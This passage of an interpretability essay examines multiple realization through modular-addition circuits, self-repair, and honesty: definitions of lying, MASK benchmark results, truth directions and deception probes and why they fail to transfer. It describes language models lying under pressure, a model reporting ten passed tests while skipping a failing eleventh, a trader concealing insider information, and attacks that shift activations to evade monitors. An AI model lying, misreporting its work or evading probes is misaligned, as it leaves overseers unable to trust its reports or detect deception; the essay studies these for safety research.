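Bechtel and Mundale also argued that neuroscientists map the brain using psychological functions and comparisons between species, which would make little sense if psychological states were multiply realized. Aizawa and Gillett reply that multiple realization doesn't isolate psychology from neuroscience. Whatever realizes a property must be able to produce its effects, so a good theory of the property rules out some theories of its realizers, and vice versa. They cite Brian Keeley's work on electric fish, whose ways of avoiding interference between their signals evolved separately.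 Research on the mechanisms still informed research on the behaviour.

### Differences that matter

In 2000, Lawrence Shapiro proposed ignoring differences that don't affect how something performs its function. Two corkscrews of the same design, one steel and one aluminium, pull corks in the same way, so he counts them as one realizer. A waiter's corkscrew and a winged corkscrew count as two, because the first pulls the cork with a single lever that rests on the rim of the bottle and the second with two levers that turn gears.

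Two mechanisms count as one realizer if they don't differ in any way that matters to the function. If they do differ in such a way, Shapiro argues, they belong to different kinds and may share only the uninteresting fact that they both remove corks. Genuine multiple realization would then be a reason to doubt that the property is scientifically interesting. Kim made a related point in a 1999 passage that Aizawa and Gillett quote. He saw no clear reason to count two realizers as distinct unless they differ significantly in their causal powers and in the laws they obey.

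Aizawa and Gillett think such arguments wrongly assume that a realizer has the same causal powers as the property it realizes. Their counterexample is a channel in the wall of a neuron that lets potassium ions through and blocks other ions. It consists of several proteins that together form a gate and change position when the voltage changes. No single protein can do what the channel does. Proteins with quite different powers might form a gate that did the same thing, so different parts needn't make the whole behave differently.

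The reply shows that different mechanisms can give a system the same power, but not that they share anything else worth knowing. A full answer to Shapiro's complaint would require two mechanisms that perform the same function in different ways and still fit some informative generalization.

Thomas Polger and Shapiro developed the corkscrew test into a set of criteria in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). Roughly, two things realize a property in different ways only if they meet four conditions:

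1. One science or model puts them in the same kind.
2. Another science or model puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that separate them in the second classification are among those that group them together in the first.
4. The difference between them is not just variation that the first classification already recognizes within the kind.

The third condition excludes the colour of a corkscrew, which has nothing to do with pulling corks. The fourth excludes cases where a difference in mechanism only reflects a difference in performance. People with slightly different eye pigments, for example, also differ slightly in which colours they can distinguish, so they are not doing exactly the same thing in different ways.

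Aizawa and Gillett use a much weaker test, which counts two realizers whenever different lower-level properties produce the same higher-level power. By this test, if one copper wire has twice the length and twice the cross-sectional area of another, the two are different realizers of the same electrical resistance. This disagreement is partly about how to use the phrase "multiple realization". The weaker test would give honesty a new realizer after almost every training run, which makes it a poor basis for a definition. But it would suit an engineer who wants to edit individual weights, because an edit that works on one network may be useless on another. The stricter criteria also need a science that already groups honest models together, which interpretability researchers don't have yet.

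### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is a better test case than honesty because researchers know exactly what the network is supposed to compute. A network that adds modulo $p$ takes two numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to $p-1$ and gives the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $p$. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how small transformers do this. The network places each number on a circle, with $a$ at the angle $wa$, where

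$$w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

The whole number $k$, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers wind round the circle. An ordinary clock has $p = 12$ and $k = 1$. Ten is at 300° and three is at 90°, so their sum is at 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of one.

The network stores each position as a pair of coordinates, so it can't simply add the angles. It has to multiply coordinates, using two identities from trigonometry:

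$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

For ten plus three, the first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and the second gives (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the coordinates of 30°. The network then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum.

### Clock and Pizza

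Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm Clock and claimed to have found another. They trained two types of small network to add modulo 59. One was a standard transformer with a single layer, which can use attention to multiply. The other had constant attention, so it couldn't multiply in this way. Both learned to put the numbers on circles, but the network with constant attention seemed to average the two points instead of adding their angles. If $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the points for $a$ and $b$, then

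$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

On a clock, ten plus three equals one, and the average of ten and three is a point inside the circle at 15°, half the angle of one. Six plus seven also equals one, but their average is at 195°, directly across the centre from 15°. Each answer therefore has its own line through the centre, and the network has to find the line closest to the average, like finding which pair of opposite pizza slices a piece of pepperoni is in. The network needs an absolute value to ignore which side of the centre the point is on, and ordinary artificial neurons can compute absolute values easily.

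The Pizza score for an answer $c$ is

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

This is the Clock score multiplied by the average's distance from the centre. Four and ten are opposite each other on a clock, so their average is at the centre, which is on every line. Pizza therefore needs several circles with different frequencies, so that numbers opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the network with constant attention, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 100% for the standard transformer.

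Their other evidence came from the scores. On a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores from the network with constant attention, and the Clock formula for about 75%. They also defined a measure, distance irrelevance, which is low if the score for the correct answer depends heavily on $a-b$, as it should in Pizza. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the standard transformer. When they varied attention strength and network width, they found sharp switches between the two algorithms, and some networks that used neither.

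Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that a network adds modulo 59 if it implements the Clock algorithm, the Pizza algorithm, or one of the less common algorithms. This looks like a clear example of a disjunction of realizers, because networks trained on the same task and data appear to add in different ways.

### A more abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. The algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a problem about a large number into problems about its factors. For example, 91 is 7 × 13. The numbers below 91 that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on. Those that leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists, so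 the two remainders together identify it.

Since 59 is prime, one can't divide its numbers into equal groups like this. But a neuron with a particular frequency can still respond to a group of answers that are close together on its circle. Those answers are spread out on the circle for a different frequency, where other neurons respond to a different group. The correct answer is in every group, so it gets the highest total score. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem and compare it to a search algorithm that two programmers can write with different data structures.

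They tested the idea on transformers and on simpler networks called multilayer perceptrons, with one to four layers. In the first layer, the input to almost every neuron was close to the sum of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$ with the same frequency. When they replaced the neurons of the multilayer perceptrons with fitted waves, the networks still got every test answer right. The later layers of transformers also needed terms that combine $a$ and $b$.

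The abstract algorithm also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, which doesn't follow from the definition of addition. Increasing the modulus from 60 to 3,600, for example, should roughly double the number of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and multilayer perceptrons. Since it holds for networks that supposedly add in different ways, it is the informative generalization that Shapiro's dilemma seemed to rule out. One known exception is networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, which use every available frequency. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

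Their theory assumes that each neuron settles on one frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, shows that a neuron trained alone on the task need not do this. A one-neuron network is an extreme case, but it means the task alone doesn't guarantee one frequency per neuron.

Several of the same researchers later went further, concluding that Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). They examined trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, treating all the neurons that shared a frequency as a group. In the supposed Clock network, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the inputs to these neurons, and the inputs plotted in those dimensions formed the same disc as in the Pizza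 network. If the conclusion is right, the two networks were never different realizers, because researchers had misdescribed the one they called Clock.

That conclusion may be too strong. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports networks trained to add modulo 31 with a distance irrelevance of 0.976 to 0.990, which is even more typical of Clock than the original example. The two findings are compatible because distance irrelevance describes a network's final scores, while the disc describes the input to its first layer of neurons. A network could begin by averaging, as Pizza does, and then correct for distance in later steps, which would make it hard to classify as either Clock or Pizza.

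Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that when a network receives the two embeddings side by side instead of combined, its neurons form a different shape, a torus (the surface of a doughnut), which takes four dimensions to describe here. The disc is a flattened projection of this torus. Counting realizers therefore requires deciding whether a shape and its projection are one mechanism or two.

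### How many ways to add modulo 59

A network that adds modulo 59 can use 29 distinct frequencies, since frequencies $k$ and $59-k$ trace the same circle in opposite directions. Suppose every network uses exactly three of them. The number of possible sets is then

$$\binom{29}{3} = \frac{29 \times 28 \times 27}{6} = 3{,}654$$

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of frequencies to a network's random starting weights, so two training runs can easily have different sets. The list of realizers has no practical limit if every difference in weights counts, 3,654 entries if only differences in the set of frequencies count, two if only the difference between Clock and Pizza counts, and one if using the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem is enough to make two networks the same realizer.

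Polger and Shapiro's criteria eliminate most of these entries. McCracken and colleagues show that neurons with different frequencies look alike once the numbers are relabelled by their order on the circle. Changing the frequency is therefore more like changing a corkscrew's metal than changing its design.

Clock and Pizza, as Zhong and colleagues describe them, meet the first three conditions. Both networks add, Clock by multiplying and Pizza by taking an absolute value. The fourth condition is harder to apply. The networks do the same thing if we compare only their final answers. If we also compare the scores, they differ in behaviour as well as mechanism, because a Pizza circle gives the correct answer a lower score when the numbers are far apart and a Clock circle doesn't. This is much as Bechtel and Mundale would expect when behaviour and mechanism are described in equal detail.

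The number of realizers also depends on what someone wants to predict. A researcher predicting which sums a network will get wrong after losing all but one circle has to distinguish Clock from Pizza, but one predicting how many frequencies to look for in a larger network doesn't. The count isn't arbitrary, because experiments can show whether the difference affects the prediction. At the level of the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, the disjunction is no longer heterogeneous, since its members share an internal structure as well as the ability to add. A description can also be too abstract to be useful. "Both networks add" is true of any two realizers of addition and doesn't help predict what is inside them. Even a detailed algorithm would fit almost any network if there were no limits on how to match its variables to neurons.

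### Several explanations of one network

Zhong and colleagues think the published Clock network multiplies coordinates, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues think it works like Pizza. These are competing explanations of a single set of weights, so they shouldn't be listed as two realizers of addition.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows how many competing explanations there can be. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that gave the correct answers by themselves. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", and found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 altogether. They also started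 with two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that matched their steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. These are toy networks, and nobody can search a language model this exhaustively.

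The 45,543 explanations of XOR in the small network reflect what researchers don't know about that one network, so they shouldn't be counted as 45,543 realizers. Similarly, a chemist who can't tell whether a stone is jadeite or nephrite has two hypotheses about it, but the stone has only one microstructure. In a disjunction of realizers, each entry is true of at least one system, or of one system on at least one occasion. As researchers gather more evidence, they should be able to rule out some explanations, but they might also find more realizers.

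The 85 circuits complicate this distinction because each would compute XOR if someone deleted the rest of the network. They are different realizers in the smaller networks that would remain. In the intact network, they overlap and run together, and a circuit's ability to work alone doesn't show that the network relies on it. To show that, researchers would also have to disable parts that belong to only one circuit and see whether the network's output changes. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests of this sort, which require an explanation to account for the components it leaves out. They also consider accepting several explanations if all are useful for prediction and control. That may be reasonable for an engineer, but it doesn't establish how many realizers a property has.

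### Self-repair

Disabling part of a language model sometimes barely changes its behavior. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) studied this in a seven-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla, using a factual recall task. It compared how much an attention layer contributed directly to the answer's score with how far the score fell when the researchers removed that layer and let later layers respond. Some layers contributed a lot, but removing them lowered the score only slightly. Later layers typically restored about 70% of the loss, so removing a layer that had contributed 10 points would lower the score by only about 3. The developers had trained the model without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and would encourage it to develop backups.

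This could be multiple realization inside one model, with one mechanism normally recalling the fact and another taking over when the first is missing. Another attention layer might retrieve the same fact, and that layer would be a good candidate for a second realizer. But McGrath and colleagues also found late layers that normally reduce the leading answer's score. If these layers reduce it less when it is already low, the score recovers without a second mechanism retrieving the fact.

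Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several families of models when they removed single attention heads on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts. Part of it came from a step near the end of the network that rescales the activations. Removing a head can make the total activation smaller, and the rescaling then gives more weight to what remains. This part of the repair is a side effect of the arithmetic and should not count as another realizer of factual recall.

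Self-repair is also far from universal. The rest of Gemma-2-2B didn't make up for the heads that Pandey silenced, since sycophantic agreement rose sharply. Even where a backup exists, it may produce answers only when someone damages the model. Such a backup belongs on a list of possible realizers, but not on a list of the mechanisms behind the model's ordinary answers.

### Do flexible mechanisms undermine interpretability?

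Some researchers see self-repair as a sign of a much deeper problem. *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)*, a sequence of posts on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, develops a paper by Matt Farr, Chris Pang, Aditya Prasad and others associated with the research group Groundless. They call the approach behind mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model by dividing it into causal parts, the causal-mechanistic paradigm. They think it depends on two doubtful assumptions: that the structure of networks will stay stable as they become more capable, and that this structure will remain relevant for predicting behaviour.

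They think self-repair counts against the second bet, because the same behaviour can survive the loss of the part that seemed to cause it. They also cite attacks in which harmful behaviour continued while a model's activations changed enough to evade monitoring. They conclude that neural computations are multiply realizable, and that this limits what causal-mechanistic methods can do for safety. The problem could get worse if developers switch to new architectures or AI systems begin to modify themselves.

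The best reply comes from a work about psychology that predates the posts. In *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, McGrath and Russin (2024) argue that a property can have many realizers and still be worth studying through one of them. (This is the philosopher Sam McGrath, not the McGrath of the self-repair experiment.) Their example is chess, which people can play with plastic pieces, coconuts or a computer. Being plastic isn't what makes a piece a pawn. But if someone is learning the rules by watching a game, it helps that the front-row pieces all have the same shape, since this suggests that they move the same way. A set of coconuts might not provide this clue, but the clue is still useful when it is there.

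McGrath and Russin use the same reasoning against a well-known dismissal of neural networks. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks at best implement the symbolic processes that psychologists had already described, so psychologists can learn little from them. This would follow if psychologists had a complete description of those processes, as chess players have a complete set of rules. But most psychological concepts are much less precise, so studying a network that implements one can show that the concept needs revising. The working definition of honesty is also incomplete, because it relies on an unsettled idea of what it means for a model to represent something as true. A detailed study of one honest model could help settle that idea.

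The reply shows that mechanisms are informative, but not that a monitor based on one mechanism will detect another. Farr and colleagues are right about this narrower point. A single realizer can help researchers understand what honesty is, but to certify that a model is not dishonest, they must know that they haven't missed any mechanism. However, self-repair is not a good reason to give up on causal experiments, since researchers discovered it by removing parts of a model and measuring the results. It is a good reason to remove several parts together.

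Modular addition also offers some evidence about whether the same structure appears in models with different designs. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies a model trained on a more complicated arithmetic task and finds a neuron whose activity almost perfectly matches what theory predicts for a network that only does modular addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines an image generator that receives pictures of two numbers and produces a picture of their sum. The generator contains the products of sines and cosines that appear in the trigonometric identities for adding angles, although it is very different from the transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied.

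These results count against the idea that every new design will use an unrelated mechanism. But the mathematics of modular addition probably allows few efficient ways to do it, which is the kind of limit Block's Disney Principle describes. Nobody has shown that there are equally few ways for a model to be honest.

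## Honesty: one mechanism or several

Researchers use the word "honesty" for several properties, so two honesty probes can disagree simply because their makers were looking for different ones. This problem doesn't arise with modular addition, where everyone agrees on what the network should compute.

### Truth, lies and deception

A statement is truthful if it matches the world, whatever the speaker believes. Ren and colleagues, who built the MASK benchmark, apply the same standard to beliefs and call a model inaccurate when it believes something false. They say a model lies when it makes a statement that differs from its belief and intends someone to accept the statement as true. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that Kretschmar and colleagues left out the intention in Liars' Bench, another benchmark from 2025, which counts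 any statement the model believes to be false as a lie.

Deception depends on what the speaker is trying to achieve. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. A model that is indifferent to the truth makes no such attempt, but its claims don't depend on what it represents as true. Under the working definition, honesty requires a model to assert things because it represents them as true.

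These definitions give different verdicts on four cases.

| Case | Is the statement true? | Is it a lie? | Is it deceptive? | Is the model honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sincere error | No | No | No | Yes |
| A false line written for a play | No | No | No | The definition doesn't apply |
| A misleading true statement | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear |
| A confident guess without a stable belief | Perhaps | No | Only if the model aims to mislead | No |

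Sincere error is the easiest case to classify. A model that represents Sydney as the capital of Australia and says so is wrong but honest. If a user asks for a scene in which a villain names the wrong capital, the model isn't lying when it writes the false sentence, because it isn't asserting it. Role-play is harder to classify when someone outside the conversation will read the result. A model that plays a company spokesperson and writes a false press statement is following an instruction, but the public may believe the statement.

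As an example of a misleading true statement, suppose a user asks whether a program is ready and the model replies that the program passed all ten tests the model ran. This is true, but the model skipped an eleventh test because it expected the program to fail. The model represents its claim as true and wouldn't have made it otherwise, so it arguably satisfies the working definition of honesty, although most people would call it dishonest. To exclude this case, we have to add that an honest model doesn't try to create false beliefs by any means. This also lengthens the list of mechanisms, because a process that selects true but misleading facts would then be a way of being dishonest.

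A model may give a different figure each time someone rephrases a neutral question, yet state one figure confidently in a report. The statement isn't a lie, because the model has no belief about the figure for it to contradict. It isn't honest either, because the model didn't arrive at the figure from anything it represents as true.

### Measuring lies with MASK

Each of the 1,500 examples in MASK concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt pressures the model to say something false. Other prompts ask about the same proposition neutrally three times, plus two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief. A second language model works out which answer each response commits to, and a program compares the answers. On 150 examples that the researchers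 labelled by hand, the automatic result agreed with their labels 86.4% of the time.

Ren and colleagues tested models in early 2025 and found that Grok 2 lied on 63% of the examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. Across 27 models, they found that the amount of computation used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. If the honesty test had been measuring knowledge instead, both correlations would have been positive. The negative correlation doesn't show that more computation makes models lie, because the models also differed in how their developers had trained them to behave.

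The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so it treats evasion and lack of belief the same as honesty. A model that states what it believes on 40 examples out of 100, lies on 30, and evades the question or has no belief on the other 30 scores 70%. A model with no stable beliefs about anything would score 100%, however confident its answers sounded. Ren and colleagues avoid this problem by also reporting the separate categories, in which none of the models they show was explicitly honest on more than 46% of the examples. A definition of dishonesty that includes indifference needs those categories as well as the score.

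Smith and colleagues doubt that every response scored as a lie on MASK is a lie. In one example, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. When asked who had probably written prompts like these, the same model often said an AI safety researcher. The researchers admit that their question may have made the model consider something it had previously ignored.

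They also worry that a prompt can change what a model believes. They told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They conclude that the instructions had probably changed its belief about its identity. If so, "I am Qwen" was a sincere error, even though it contradicts what Gemini says elsewhere. Ren and colleagues had tried to prevent both problems by avoiding obviously fictional settings and prompts with supposed new evidence. But any test that compares a belief from one conversation with a statement from another relies on the belief staying the same.

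### The parts of a lie

A lie about a fact has at least three parts, and each could vary. The model has to represent the fact, something has to make it misreport the fact, and it needs a particular falsehood to state. In the Sydney example, the user supplies the falsehood, but a model that invents a poverty rate has to produce a number that sounds plausible.

The part that leads to misreporting probably varies most. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads birds with its body and can't stop. A dog with no idea what its owner believes may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. To tell the dog from the poker player, one can change what the target believes and see whether the behaviour changes. A language model that developers have trained to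 give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog.

Suppose there were two ways to represent the fact ($R$), three ways to arrive at misreporting it ($D$) and two ways to compose the falsehood ($C$). The mechanisms of lying would then be

$$(R_1 \lor R_2) \land (D_1 \lor D_2 \lor D_3) \land (C_1 \lor C_2)$$

Written out as whole mechanisms, the disjunction has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 entries, but researchers would only have to understand seven parts. A finding about $R_1$ would apply to six of the twelve entries. If the parts combine freely, the disjunction is therefore less heterogeneous than it looks, but they may not. Smith and colleagues point out that the training with Alice might make the model treat her name as changing which answer is right. The model would then have no belief that contradicts its answer, so that combination wouldn't be a lie.

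There is some evidence that representing a fact and misreporting it are separate steps. In Pandey's experiment on Gemma-2-2B, silencing a few attention heads made the model far more sycophantic without affecting how well it judged statements. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) cites a related result by Galeone and colleagues, in which the direction for recognizing a subject was orthogonal to the model's refusal to answer questions about it. A probe could therefore track either step. It might react to the villain's line in the play if it tracked the representation of falsehood, and it should also react to the report of ten passed tests if it tracked the decision to mislead.

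### How an intention could relate to a mechanism

Even this division assumes that "deciding to misreport" corresponds to something researchers can find. In a 2025 essay that Smith and colleagues cite, Eleni Angelou and Lewis Smith questioned that assumption. They distinguished intentional descriptions, which mention beliefs and aims, from algorithmic descriptions of how a network computes its output. They argued that researchers who hope to detect deception from a model's internals need to know how the two kinds of description are related, and described several ways they might be.

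An intentional state might match a single internal variable. The usual example is refusal, since some models have a direction in activation space that reliably triggers it. An intentional state might also combine several simpler states. Strategic deception, for instance, plausibly requires an AI to model the world, itself and the user, maintain a persistent goal, and have a way to hide its reasoning. A network might also have redundant versions of the same state. For example, it might store one fact in three slightly different ways and use a different version depending on how a question is phrased.

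Finally, there might be no matching part. Many chess programs choose moves by searching through possible continuations. Such a program may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another's attack, without having a component for them. These attacks result from the search. Angelou and Smith compared someone looking for the deception circuit in a system like this to Gilbert Ryle's visitor, who has seen all the buildings of a university and asks where the university is.

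If a single variable realized honesty in a model, the disjunctive definition would list that variable as one realizer. If the model had redundant versions of the variable, the definition would need a disjunction for that model alone. If no part of the model matched honesty, the realizer would be the whole network. Every new model would then add an entire network to the list, and nobody could use the list for monitoring.

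A commenter thought the essay went too far, arguing that researchers had already caught some models believing one thing and saying another. The commenter cited work in which a model evaluated the truth of a statement separately from deciding whether to lie about it. The commenter also argued that even a very complicated state has some implementation, that it would be useful to learn that the state occupied only half of the network, and that researchers could make progress on particular states without a general theory. Smith replied that they didn't disagree much. He and Angelou were objecting to plans that take a simple match for granted, and he conceded that a probe trained on labelled examples might not require solving the general problem.

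The commenter also suggested getting around the problem by finding the facts stored in a model and comparing them with the model's output. Smith doubted that this would work for every belief. A model may store in a specific place the fact that Paris is in France, but its belief that a safeguard is adequate could be much harder to locate. He added that the comparison would not detect a model that is indifferent to the truth.

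The essay shows that deception might not match any part of a network, but gives little reason to think that it doesn't. In their later paper, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda treat this as an empirical question. They expect the simpler, reflex-like kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms. They also point out that any detector needs a consistent sign to work on new cases, but that the sign doesn't have to be part of the lie. Police interrogators, for example, rely on stress, though people can lie without it. Complex deception did have a consistent sign in the models of 2025, because they could rarely carry it out without writing down their plans.

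### The search for a truth direction

If all lies about facts shared a representation of truth, a single probe might detect that representation. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's activations to predict whether statements were true. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then found that a straight line through activation space often separated true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann soon showed that classifiers like Azaria and Mitchell's lost roughly 20% of their accuracy on statements with an added "not". In 2024, Bürger and colleagues explained much of that failure by using two dimensions instead of one.

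Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, tested the idea on more varied material. They gave three models questions from seven datasets, which covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. For each dataset, they trained a probe to tell from the activations at the end of an answer whether the answer was correct. They then tried each probe on the other datasets and compared the directions $u$ and $v$ of every pair by their cosine similarity:

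$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between two probes' directions is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The probes for two datasets of general-knowledge questions had a similarity above 0.7, and each worked on the other's dataset. Most pairs were below 0.5, and most probes did much worse on datasets they weren't trained on. When the researchers forced the probes to use few dimensions, most pairs shared less than 15% of those dimensions. Training on six datasets didn't produce a probe that worked well on the seventh, and neither did any weighted sum of the six separate probes.

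The word "orthogonal" overstates these results. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, whereas two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional space used here would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The correlation between similarity and successful transfer was 0.59, so similarity accounted for only about a third of the variation. The experiment also measures accuracy, not honesty. A model that gets a sum wrong has usually made a sincere error, and a probe for wrong answers may be detecting something like uncertainty, which could well differ between arithmetic and biology.

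Two recent papers add evidence on both sides. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compares directions from three question sets in five models and finds no pair with a cosine above 0.31. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) finds that the truth direction changes from layer to layer. It appears in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks, and even a simple instruction to judge correctness alters it. A study that used only one layer could therefore miss a signal that two tasks share.

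Ying and colleagues argue that comparing probes by ordinary cosine similarity is part of the problem. In a model with 8,192 dimensions, their data varied along fewer than 100, so cosine similarity mostly measures differences that have no effect on a probe's classifications. When they weighted each dimension by how much the data varied along it, similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between domains, up from 56%. They also extracted several directions that worked in every domain, removed them, and found further directions that worked in only one. General and domain-specific signals therefore coexist, and each research team may have found the kind that its method was more likely to detect.

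### Probes for deception

A statement can be false without anyone lying, so some researchers train probes on the intention to deceive instead. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the best-known version in 2025, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The model is given a simple fact, such as one about blue whales, as if it had said it, once after instructions to pretend to be honest and once after instructions to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instructions were present. Its training leaves out the last five tokens so that it can't rely on whether the sentence is true.

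This probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on more realistic lies, such as a simulated trader hiding its use of inside information. This means that it scored a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer more than 96% of the time. But it also flagged some completely honest responses. Natarajan and colleagues tried the same method on Gemma 2 9B with ten datasets, several of them from Liars' Bench. The six scenarios in Liars' Bench vary what the lie is about and why the model tells it. The AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the model is openly asked to lie, but only 0.374 on MASK's questions about known facts, where the probe scored a randomly chosen honest answer higher than a randomly chosen lie about 63% of the time.

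They then wrote new pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffs, white lies and concealment. The average score was 0.689 with the original instructions, 0.721 with the best single replacement, and 0.797 when they chose the best probe for each dataset. The last figure is inflated because they chose each probe after seeing the scores. In a fairer test, they generated examples of each kind of deception and checked whether the probe designed for it ranked among the top three. It did in 8 of the 16 cases, compared with about 3 expected by chance.

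Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception is inherently heterogeneous and that organizations should build probes for the specific kinds they worry about. The advice is sensible, but the results don't fully support the conclusion. In an analysis of 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. This shows how much a probe depends on its training, but it is weak evidence of how many mechanisms the model has. Some of their results suggest a shared mechanism. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave similar scores to the same responses, with correlations from 0.84 to 0.97.

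*Rift* (2026) reports much better transfer. A probe trained on lies told in role-play also detected lies in a bluffing game, and one trained on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with a perfect score. The models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and were told to lie. An instruction to lie probably leaves a similar trace in any language, so the result may not extend to lies that a model tells without being told to.

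### What failed transfer shows

A probe can fail on a new kind of lie even if the mechanism is the same. Suppose two numbers inside a model are relevant. The first, $x$, rises by 1 whenever the model misreports something. The second, $y$, rises when the text mentions deceiving people. In the training examples, the lies follow an instruction to deceive, so they raise $x$ by 1 and $y$ by 3. A simple probe that weights each number by this difference computes

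$$\text{score} = x + 3y$$

A second set contains lies that nobody asked for, and its honest examples happen to include a warning against deceiving customers. In this set, lying still raises $x$ by 1 but lowers $y$ by 1, so a lie scores 1 − 3 = −2 relative to an honest answer. The probe therefore rates the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies, although $x$ alone would have separated lies from honest answers in both sets.

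Something like this may explain the poor score on MASK. In one example Natarajan and colleagues examined, the model speaks for Boeing, and its instructions encourage it to protect the company. When the model truthfully answered a question about the 737 MAX, the original probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suspect that the probe was reacting to the model's departure from its role. They also found that the probe flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

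Labels can cause the same confusion. Ying and colleagues built one dataset by telling a model to pretend to be a dishonest person, then labeled its true statements as lies because they violated what the user expected. A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. Reversing its verdicts would raise the score to about 0.72, so it had learned a good deal about literal truth, but with true and false swapped. Their sycophancy dataset counts a model's new answer as a lie if the model switched to it after a user claimed relevant expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and disagreed with its original one. Some of these changes could be sincere, because an expert's opinion is evidence, and a probe for lying should not be expected to flag sincere changes.

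Successful transfer doesn't establish a single mechanism either, because a probe that detects every known lie could be responding to several mechanisms. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction could be a sum of specific ones, with only the specific ones affecting what the model says. A probe using such a sum would act as a disjunction, since it would give a high score if any of several separate signals were strong. Consistent with this, Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven of their datasets did about as well as one made by adding up the seven separate probes.

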